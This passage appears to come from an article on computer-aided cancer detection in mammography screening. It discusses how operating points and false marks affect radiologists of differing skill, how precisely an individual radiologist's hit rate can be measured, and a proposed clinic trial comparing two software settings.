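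Gadala and colleagues cite other work suggesting that false marks on harmless features that resemble cancer can help readers understand what the software can detect. Two operating points that produce the same number of false marks may therefore affect readers differently, depending on what the software marks.

Different readers may also benefit from different operating points. In a study by Povyakalo and colleagues, also described by Gadala and colleagues, computer aid helped less able readers more, mostly with the easier targets. With difficult targets, it made only the more able readers less sensitive. This fits the earlier suggestion that an aid's misses mislead skilled users most, but a setting with fewer misses would also show them more false marks.

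Gadala and colleagues think it is feasible to measure individual radiologists' misses and false alarms, but this would be slow in screening. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and a radiologist reads 5,000 examinations a year, she sees 30 cancers. After a year, a measured hit rate of 85 per cent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to tell most radiologists apart. A test set with 100 known cancers would narrow the margin to 7 points in a few days. But radiologists read differently when they know that cancers are common, so a setting chosen from test results may not suit their everyday work.

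These studies measure what radiologists find, and don't show whether a choice of operating points makes them trust the software more or use it for longer. A clinic could test both. Each radiologist would read images at two settings in random order, without knowing which was active, and then choose one for the following year. The clinic would record how often each radiologist opened the software's marks, how many cancers were later found in images they had passed as clear, and whether they were still using the software at the end of the year.
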